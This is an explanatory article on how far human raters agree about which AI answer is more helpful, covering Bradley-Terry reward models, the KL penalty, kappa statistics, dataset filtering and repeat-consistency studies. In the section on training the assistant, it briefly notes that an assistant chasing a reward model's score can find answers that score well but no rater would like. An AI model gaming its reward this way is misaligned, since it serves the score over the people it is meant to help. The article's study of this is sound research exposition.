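# How far raters agree on which AI answer is more helpful, and what their disagreement does to training

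## How ratings of helpfulness become a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Predicting text well does not make a program useful to someone with a question, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People known as raters, annotators or labelers read two answers to the same request and pick the more helpful one. Developers then adjust the assistant to produce more answers like the ones the raters picked. The raters, many of whom are paid contractors, often disagree with one another.

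Take the request "How long should I boil an egg?" and two answers to it.

Answer A: "Lower the egg into boiling water and start the clock. Seven minutes gives a soft yolk, eleven a hard one. Then put the egg in cold water, which stops the cooking and makes it easier to peel."

Answer B: "Seven minutes for soft, eleven for hard."

Both answers give the same times. Someone who has never boiled an egg will probably want A, and someone whose water is already boiling will probably want B. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general case, in which one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and there may be no single correct preference.

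### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Much later work uses variations of this procedure. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, then trained a language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers and used the result as a starting model. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair is one judgment of which answer is better.

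Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were judging answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if it was very unclear. With the egg question, a rater has to guess whether the user is a beginner, so two raters with identical tastes could disagree about whether A or B is better because they guessed differently.

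No company can put every answer that an assistant writes during training in front of a person. The developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

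P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, a gap of 2 makes it 88%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Only the gap matters, and adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.)

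Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. For each comparison, they compute the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the answer the rater chose, and training lowers the average of these numbers. Suppose 100 raters compare the egg answers and 60 choose A. The best fit is the score gap at which the formula gives A a 60% probability, which is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

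The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so each answer gets one score that applies to everyone. It treats disagreement as chance, with every rater having the same probability of picking A. The gap between the scores is 0.41 if a hundred people would each pick A six times in ten, and it is also 0.41 if sixty beginners always pick A and forty cooks always pick B.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says that developers combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into this one number, along with the rater's culture and the interface's influence on the rater. The classical result that would justify a single score is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem, which applies to people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially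 none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change during and after the rating, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choices are complex.

Still, the assumption can work as a rough approximation. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. The small drop suggests that the scores mostly captured preferences these raters shared. But OpenAI had picked all of them with the same screening test, so they are a poor sample of everyone who might ask the model a question.

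### Training the assistant on the scores

In the last step, the assistant answers a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer instead of the raters. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters' judgment, and an assistant that chases the score hard enough will find answers that score well and that no rater would like. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Apart from an optional extra term that preserves the model's general language skills, the assistant's training maximizes the average of

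score − β × log(p / p0)

where p is the probability that the assistant now gives to its answer and p0 is the probability that the starting model gave to the same answer. The penalty grows as the assistant comes to favor answers that the starting model would rarely have written. Averaged over the assistant's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so papers call this the KL penalty. The number β sets its strength.

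The strength of the penalty, β, matters a good deal for a disputed pair. If the starting model gives only answers A (the long one) and B, and gives them equally often, the target above is highest when the assistant gives A and B in the ratio exp((rA − rB)/β) to 1. With a gap of 0.41 and β at 1, the assistant gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and the assistant gives A 98% of the time. Without any penalty, it would always give A. Real training has far more than two possible answers and usually stops short of the optimum, but it moves in the same direction, so a modest majority among raters can turn into a nearly fixed habit in the assistant.

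### Measuring how far raters agree

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer. In the egg example, where 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, two raters drawn at random would both choose A 36% of the time and both choose B 16% of the time. They would therefore agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if each chose by tossing a coin.

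Because guessing alone produces so much agreement, researchers often report kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. With two answers to choose from, if each rater picks the first about as often as the second, chance agreement is 50%. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46, and a rate of 63% gives 0.26. Ouyang and colleagues measured an agreement rate of 72.6%, close to the first example, among the contractors who produced their training data.

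Raters could reach a kappa of 0.46 by being unanimous on 46 pairs in every 100 and tossing coins over the other 54. They could also reach it if 84% of them favored the same answer on every pair. These situations would call for different remedies, but they produce the same average agreement. Both examples assume that raters pick the left-hand and right-hand answers equally often. If both raters picked the left-hand answer 80% of the time out of habit, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, and an agreement rate of 73% would give a kappa of only 0.16.

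Some developers ask raters how much better one answer is, as well as which one they prefer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, three to five raters graded each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). On such a scale, ordinary kappa counts small and large disagreements equally. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement by its size, and the common quadratic version squares the distance between grades, so grades three steps apart count nine times as much as grades one step apart. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they computed it after removing outlying grades and the pairs with the widest disagreement, so it measures agreement in the cleaned dataset, not in the raters' original grades.

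### Noise and preference difference

Two raters can disagree about the egg answers because of noise or because of a preference difference. Noise is variation that reflects no lasting difference between the raters. For example, a tired rater may skim both texts and click A, but would have chosen B on any other day. A preference difference is a lasting difference in what people want or need from an answer, such as when one rater always wants short answers and the other always wants explanations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise lists label noise and preference ambiguity as separate problems.

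Noise and real differences in preference need different remedies. If raters disagree because of careless slips, a developer can collect more ratings of the same pair, and the slips will tend to cancel. If forty people in a hundred really want the short answer, more ratings will only make the estimate of that share more precise. The developer would lose information about what users need by treating those forty as mistaken, but would add errors to the training data if it treated every slip as a considered view.

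Developers can't tell from a single comparison whether raters disagree because their preferences differ or because of noise, and they often have to act without knowing. For each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues kept the three grades that were closest together, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. They reasoned that the task must have been too subjective or that raters had missed something important. They would have dropped the egg answers if three raters had graded the pair −2, +2 and +2. If the grades had been −1, +1 and +1, the average would have rounded to 0. Pairs with a rounded average of 0 stayed in the public release, but Wang and colleagues did not train their reward models on them.

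### Where human comparisons enter training in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result, for instance against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria, and have an AI judge (a language model in place of a human rater) assess an answer against each one. A checker could confirm that both egg answers give the right times, but not which is more helpful, and human comparisons are still used for that kind of judgment. Wang and colleagues make the same point with stories, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can easily verify.

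*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's account of one of its open models, describes training first on checkable rewards, then on human feedback, then on checkable rewards again. The reward model for the middle stage was a generative one, a language model that reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring each from 1 to 5. The developers trained it to match human judgments from Wang and colleagues' dataset and from Arena, a website where visitors vote between two assistants' answers. They also adjusted the scores for length so that, other things being equal, the shortest of the sixteen answers to a prompt gained half a point over the longest. An adjustment of that size could give B the higher score on the egg question even if a narrow majority of raters preferred A.

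Old judgments can stay in use for years this way. Wang and colleagues began collecting theirs around August 2024, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using the same data for its own human-feedback stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe with no new human labels, in which an existing open reward model supplies the scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) still uses the Bradley-Terry approach, fitting a generative reward model to pairwise preferences with much the same loss as for a model that returns a plain score. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes regular rounds of new human ratings and comparisons, which the developers treat as the ultimate ground truth about conversational quality and use to recalibrate both an AI judge and a reward model.

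The largest companies publish less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions paid workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors, experienced professionals and people's use of the company's products, but does not specify whether these include comparisons.

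Developers rely heavily on these judgments. Whether they should depends partly on whether the person who chose the long egg answer today would choose it again next month, and whether another rater would choose it too. It also depends on what the reward model and the assistant learn from pairs on which raters change their minds or disagree.

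## How often raters agree on which answer is more helpful

Two people choosing between the same two answers typically agree a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed at random. OpenAI measured 72% agreement in 2020 among freelancers who compared short summaries, and 71% in 2025 among professionals who spent an hour or more comparing finished work in their own fields. Other measurements range from about 63% to 77%, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in the tasks and raters.

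### Choices between answers

The earliest figures look much worse. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked paid raters to choose among four texts. In one task the raters picked the most positive continuation of a passage from a book, and in another they picked the best summary of a Reddit post. When the researchers judged some items themselves, they chose the same text as the raters 38% of the time on the continuations and 46% on the summaries, and they agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

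With four texts to choose from, though, guessing would produce only 25% agreement. The researchers' 60% agreement with each other corresponds to a kappa of 0.47, about the same as 73% agreement on a choice between two texts. Their agreement with the raters was still poor after this correction, with a kappa of 0.17 on the continuations and 0.28 on the summaries. The raters had either understood the task differently from the researchers or taken less care over it.

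Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to close that gap. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough in a paid trial. The raters compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and on the training data they agreed with each other 72% of the time. On summaries from the model whose output the researchers had judged most often, raters agreed with researchers 77% (±2 points) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points). Since raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, choosing raters more carefully would have gained little.

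The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model and the other from a person. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. People can persuade each other in discussion, so the 95% doesn't measure independent judgment, but it does suggest that the researchers rarely held firm and opposite views about a summary.

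InstructGPT's raters judged a much wider range of requests and agreed at almost the same rate, 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, and these raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The screening test measured sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful answers, and using it to select raters evidently didn't increase agreement.

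Anthropic was less strict with its raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They checked the workers' writing and conversation skills but didn't select them for agreement. When the researchers judged about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, even though the dataset left out comparisons on which a worker had expressed the weakest preference.

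The low figure could have several causes. In a sample of 320, chance alone could move it by about five points either way. The sample came from a test set that also included a different task, in which workers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because a model trained to predict the workers' choices did worse on it than on the full test set. The workers were also judging replies to messages they had written themselves, so they knew better than the researchers what they had wanted.

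The 71% from 2025 comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. Experts in 44 occupations made blind comparisons of documents, spreadsheets and other work by an AI model and a human professional, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. Their agreement rate was 70.8%, counting half an agreement when one expert chose a tie and another chose a winner. Choosing win, tie or loss at random with equal probability would give 56% under this rule, compared with 50% for a random choice between two answers, so 71% is slightly less impressive here than it would be if experts had to pick a winner.

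The table compares these measurements. Each kappa is calculated from the agreement rate, assuming people picked every position equally often.

| Source | Whose choices | What they chose between | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers and raters | Four continuations of a passage | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers and raters | Four summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
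| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Four continuations or summaries | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other | Two summaries | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and raters | Two summaries | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Two summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced the training data | Answers to a customer's prompt | 72.6% | 0.45 |
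| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who did not | Answers to a customer's prompt | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | Two replies in a conversation | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals with each other | Work by an AI model and by a person | 70.8% (ties count half) | – |

Agreement was no higher among professionals in 2025 than among freelancers in 2020, probably in part because the choices have become harder. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on work by the weaker models, which experts could more easily tell apart from a professional's. In a pilot study described in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found that raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently, so the researchers asked only whether a reply was reasonable.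 As assistants improve, raters will see more pairs in which both answers are good, and agreement could fall even if the raters are as careful as ever.

### What happens when the scale changes

For many datasets, researchers report only a kappa, often calculated from ratings on a scale with several grades, and these figures don't belong in the table above. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports two of them. One is for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, in which four raters per pair chose an answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. The weighted kappa was 0.268.

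The other dataset was NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), in which at least three raters scored each answer separately on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's scores for two answers as that rater's preference, put back the pairs that NVIDIA had removed for high disagreement, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs that raters disputed, because a kappa of 0.268 gives little idea of how many there were. Raters preferred opposite answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. HelpSteer2 has the larger share of these strong disagreements even though its kappa is higher. Zhang and colleagues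 attribute most of the disagreement to differences in what individual raters wanted, and less to mistakes.

Subasic and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.33 for UPHELD, a dataset of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Five raters judged each reply, and all five gave the same score about a quarter of the time. They scored how closely a model's reply matched the scriptwriter's in content (on five levels) and in style (on three), and whether it was a reasonable thing to say (yes or no), rather than choosing the more helpful of two answers. Five raters also all agree less often than two do. If any two raters agreed on 72% of two-way choices, and the more popular answer was equally popular in every pair, all five would agree on only about 40% of them.

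*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how people judge the beauty of images, illustrates how much the scale affects agreement. When five raters compared two images and could choose either one or a tie, they were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs. When they scored single images from 1 to 5, they were unanimous on 5.7% of images. Most of this gap comes from the number of options. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences between the same pairs, the kappas were much closer, at 0.306 for the converted scores and 0.373 for the direct comparisons.

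Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item deserves the same label. *PairPref* (2026) tests when an assistant should use what it remembers about someone's preferences. Two people checked the test materials, and on one of the checks they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.01. Both had given almost every item the same label, so the formula put chance agreement at 97.77%. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows how well they judged the few exceptions.

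### How filtering produces a kappa of 0.89

The kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference is much higher than these figures, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after filtering. They used only the three closest grades for each pair and dropped pairs on which those three spanned more than two points. They had over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, required relevant degrees or work experience for science and programming questions, and credit the high figure partly to such standards.

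The difference between this 0.89 and the 0.389 for HelpSteer2 cannot be attributed to filtering alone, because the scales and samples also differ. The HelpSteer2 figure uses differences between separate scores for each answer, while HelpSteer3-Preference uses direct grades of the pair. HelpSteer2 consists of English prompts with most of the programming removed, while more than half of HelpSteer3-Preference consists of science, programming and multilingual prompts.

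*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) allows a cleaner comparison because it reports kappa before and after filtering. Its raters graded pairs of HelpSteer2 answers on the same scale from −3 to +3. The raw grades had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest grades for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs with the widest spread raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average grade rounded to 0, which made up 22% of the remainder, raised it to 0.878.

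This procedure would produce a high kappa from almost any grades, even random ones. Suppose three people grade every pair by rolling a die, with one face for each of the six grades. (The scale has no 0.) Their raw kappa is 0. Three dice can land in 216 ways, and in 60 of these the grades span no more than two points:

- in 27, all three grades are −3, −2 or −1;
- in another 27, all three are 1, 2 or 3;
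- in the other 6, the grades are a mixture of −1 and 1.

If the researchers keep only those 60 cases, the squared difference between two grades of the same pair averages 1.47. Between grades of different pairs, it averages 8.6. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of these numbers:

1 − 1.47/8.6 = 0.83

Random ratings would score 0.83, or 0.86 after dropping the six mixtures whose averages round to 0. NVIDIA's raters scored 0.843 and 0.878, respectively.

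NVIDIA's raters agreed far more than dice would. Their raw kappa was 0.489, compared with 0 for dice, and the rule about spread removed 10% of their pairs, compared with 72% in the dice example. The raw kappa and the number of pairs kept are the evidence for this, because the filtered kappa mainly reflects the rule for choosing which grades to keep.

Agreement in the original HelpSteer2 ratings rose only partly because of filtering. The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept the three closest scores. Removing the most disputed pairs then raised it to 0.791. Because they made several of these changes together, it is impossible to tell how much of the first rise came from clearer guidelines. By the end, the researchers and their contractor had excluded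 about half of all the ratings.

Higher agreement in the data doesn't guarantee a better reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which raters had expressed little confidence, their reward model became less accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help.

### What an agreement rate of 72% can mean

Suppose that all raters want the same thing, that one answer in each pair is better, and that each rater picks it 83% of the time and slips the other 17%. Two raters agree when both pick the better answer or both slip:

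0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72

Now let three raters vote. The majority picks the better answer if all three raters do, or if exactly two of them do:

0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 0.92

A fourth person, who also picks the better answer 83% of the time, matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78

Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the part of their data that had enough ratings. A single rater matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched it 77% of the time. The example predicts both numbers almost exactly.

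Agreement rates can't show whether raters share a standard and make mistakes or have different preferences, however many raters take part. If raters share a standard and each independently makes mistakes 17% of the time, two people drawn at random agree 72% of the time, and a fourth person matches the majority of three 78% of the time. The rates are the same if nobody makes mistakes but, on every pair, 83% of people prefer one answer and 17% prefer the other. A developer who goes with the majority is correcting errors in the first case, but overruling 17% of users on every question in the second. Having raters judge the same pair again can help distinguish the two, because raters who make independent mistakes would repeat their own choice only 72% of the time, while those with settled preferences would always repeat it.

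The voting result does count against another explanation, the mixture of unanimous pairs and coin tosses from the discussion of kappa. If raters were unanimous on 44% of pairs and tossed coins on the rest, two raters would also agree 72% of the time. But voting wouldn't improve the match with researchers, because the majority of three coin tosses predicts a fourth no better than a single toss does. The match should have stayed at 72%, and it rose to 77%. The rise is not overwhelming evidence, since similar figures in the same study have margins of two to four points, but it suggests that opinion leaned clearly to one side on many of the disputed pairs.

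### How many raters a pair needs

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. The HelpSteer2 team began with three ratings and added two more when the first three were far apart, for an average of 3.41 ratings. The number of ratings needed depends on how evenly opinion is divided.

If opinion divides 83 to 17, a single rater picks the more popular answer 83% of the time, the majority of three raters picks it 92% of the time, and the majority of five 96%. Adding more raters raises this only slightly. Another person will agree with the majority of five 81% of the time, and could never agree with a larger majority more than 83% of the time, because 17 people in 100 choose the other answer.

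The egg answers from the beginning, which split opinion 60 to 40, are much harder. Three raters pick the more popular answer 65% of the time, and five raters pick it 68% of the time. A developer would need about 65 raters to get the more popular answer 95% of the time.

Three raters are also too few to show whether people disagree about a pair at all. All three would choose the same egg answer 28% of the time, and a developer would then see no sign that 40% of people disagree. On a pair where people split 83 to 17, at least one of the three would dissent 42% of the time. If a dataset had equal numbers of both kinds of pair, and the developer kept only those with unanimous votes, about a third of the remaining pairs would be ones where people split 60 to 40.

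A developer would need more than 90 raters to estimate how people divide over the egg answers to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. With money for 9,000 judgments, the developer could collect one on each of 9,000 pairs, three on each of 3,000, or 90 on each of 100. Collecting one judgment per pair covers the widest range of questions, but it doesn't directly show which pairs people would disagree about.

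## Whether one rater gives the same answer twice

Having a rater compare the same two answers twice helps separate noise from lasting preferences. Raters with settled tastes keep making the same choice, while raters whose choices are pure noise disagree with themselves as often as with others.

Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Let q be one rater's probability of choosing answer A from a pair, and let p be the average of q over all raters. Then:

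agreement between two raters = p² + (1 − p)²

repeat consistency = p² + (1 − p)² + 2 × (variance of q)

The gap between how often a rater repeats their own choice and how often two raters agree is twice the variance of q, so it measures how much raters really differ. With the egg answers, suppose 60% of raters choose the long one 90% of the time and the other 40% choose it 15% of the time. The long answer still gets 60% of the choices and two raters still agree 52% of the time, but a rater repeats their own choice 79% of the time.

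To measure a rater's consistency, researchers need the same person to judge the same answers twice, but most preference datasets contain few such repeats. The delay between the two must be long enough for raters to forget their first judgment, but short enough that their needs haven't changed.

### A repeat test after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember details about their users, includes a small test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants read pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers but used stored details about the participant for only one. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive and marked it as much or slightly better, or called the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred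 the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%).

This rate of agreement is low, given that the participants knew what they had wanted from each question and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. But some of the other 24 judgments may have been moves from a preference to "about the same", which also counted as changes, rather than reversals. In the main study, participants called 18% of pairs about the same. Someone answering at random in those proportions would match an earlier preference 41% of the time, not 50%. With only 75 comparisons, chance could also move the result by about ten percentage points either way.

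People repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59%). In so small a sample, this difference could easily be chance, though a passing mood should change slight preferences more easily than strong ones. The researchers then used only strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 673. This probably removed some noise, but it also removed many preferences that people would have repeated.

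Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no agreement rate between raters to compare with the 68%. The 72% agreement that other studies found comes from different tasks. If repeat consistency on those tasks were also about 70%, nearly all the disagreement would be noise rather than lasting differences in preference, but ten people are too few to establish that.

### Opinions that people form when asked

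Survey researchers have known about this problem since at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy questions, asked months apart, had almost no correlation. He called these answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion gave one anyway, and later researchers suggested they did so to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

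The psychologist Paul Slovic studied people who have reasons for their answers but put them together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In experiments published in 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, apply this research to AI training. They divide raters' responses into four kinds, each with its own remedy:

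- **Non-attitude:** The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it. Developers should discard the response or give it less weight.
- **Constructed preference:** The rater forms a judgment on the spot, and different wording or context could change it. Developers should ask the question more carefully.
- **Measurement artifact:** The response reflects a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the task. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
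- **Genuine preference:** The response reflects what the rater values. Developers should train on it.

They propose repeating items to detect non-attitudes and rewording them to detect constructed preferences. Neither test would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean something other than what the developer intended.

### Repeated answers in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for these patterns. One comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries conversed with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which they did not see.

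Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had scored very similar material twice. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about burying a geocache.

In 71 of the 136 pairs, the two answers differed, so the rater may have had a reason to score them differently. The researchers narrowed the set to 44 cases with the same prompt, answer and model, and sorted these by kind.

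| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The reply to "Hello", with scores of 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, with scores of 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, with scores of 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, with scores of 63 and 85 |

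These proportions don't describe raters in general, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their conflicting scores. That excluded people who gave the same answer similar scores twice. The researchers also inferred from the content what raters were thinking. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about it, and 18 of the 25 non-attitudes involved greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries. Raters may still have settled views about other kinds of answers, such as medical explanations.

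In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have scored both copies of the answer at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM participants continued with one model and scored two of its answers to each new message, and those two answers could be identical. One person gave 100 and 50 to identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." Few people would type that sentence in two separate conversations, so this person probably saw both copies at once and may simply have picked one. The three scores for the greeting can't all have come from one screen, because participants never scored more than two answers from the same model at once. But participants took 70 minutes on average to complete the study, so even judgments from separate conversations were usually much closer together in time than Converse's.

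In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues also report a much higher rate for PRISM, with conflicting scores in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations began with up to four answers from different models, and pairing the answers to each opening message would give roughly that many pairs. If the larger pool consists mainly of such pairs, the 54.9% mostly reflects people scoring different answers differently, as they were asked to. The 19.9% is closer to a measure of inconsistency, though it also includes answers that weren't identical.

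### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), concerns harm rather than helpfulness. It asked 100 people to score the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Nobody scored a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores within seven pairs of similar requests. The same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%).

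But similar requests can deserve different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three of their seven pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those three, the two scores a person gave differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

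The rate of large differences varied from 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave the reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. But a single researcher had decided which pairs were equivalent. On average, people scored one reactor request 15 points higher than the other, so either the wording swayed many of them in the same direction or they saw a real difference that the researcher missed.

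Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and counted raters as inconsistent if their scores varied widely within a theme compared with a random selection of their own scores. Because this measure compares scores for different requests rather than repeat judgments of the same one, a careful rater who gave 10 to a mild request about privacy and 90 to a severe one would look inconsistent.

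The researchers then simulated votes by five raters at a time. The majority verdict changed on 17 requests when only the steadier half of the raters could vote, and on 11 when only the less steady half could. The first count is 11% of the 150 requests and the two counts together are almost 19%, so the published figure may combine them. Changing who votes affects some verdicts, but the simulation doesn't show that the steadier raters' verdicts are better.

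Raters can be much more consistent when they judge something other than quality or harm. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. One point is a quarter of the scale's range, so this is a looser standard than 15 points out of 100.

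### When scores and comparisons conflict

Slovic's work suggests also asking about the same preference in two ways. If the preference is settled, the answer that wins a direct comparison should also get the higher score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for 1,000 answers, one at a time, and comparisons of the same answers in 500 pairs. The scores and comparisons agreed on only 41% of pairs.

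Most of the conflicts involved a tie. On 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and on 14% they gave opposite winners. When both gave a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. Overall, the methods agreed on 41% of pairs, only slightly more than the 33% expected by chance given how often each produced ties and winners (kappa = 0.11).

Thirteen people did the scoring and another 13 did the comparing, so the conflict between scores and comparisons doesn't show that individual raters contradicted themselves. Some of it must be ordinary disagreement between people. Even among those comparing pairs, a fourth rater matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

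The method may also have changed what raters paid attention to. In one example, the people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people scoring them separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also had raters score both answers in a pair together. These scores conflicted with the separate scores on 58% of pairs, although raters used the same scale both times. Seeing the other answer may therefore affect ratings as much as choosing a winner instead of giving a number does. The researchers didn't repeat either method with the same people, so it isn't clear how much of the 58% is noise.

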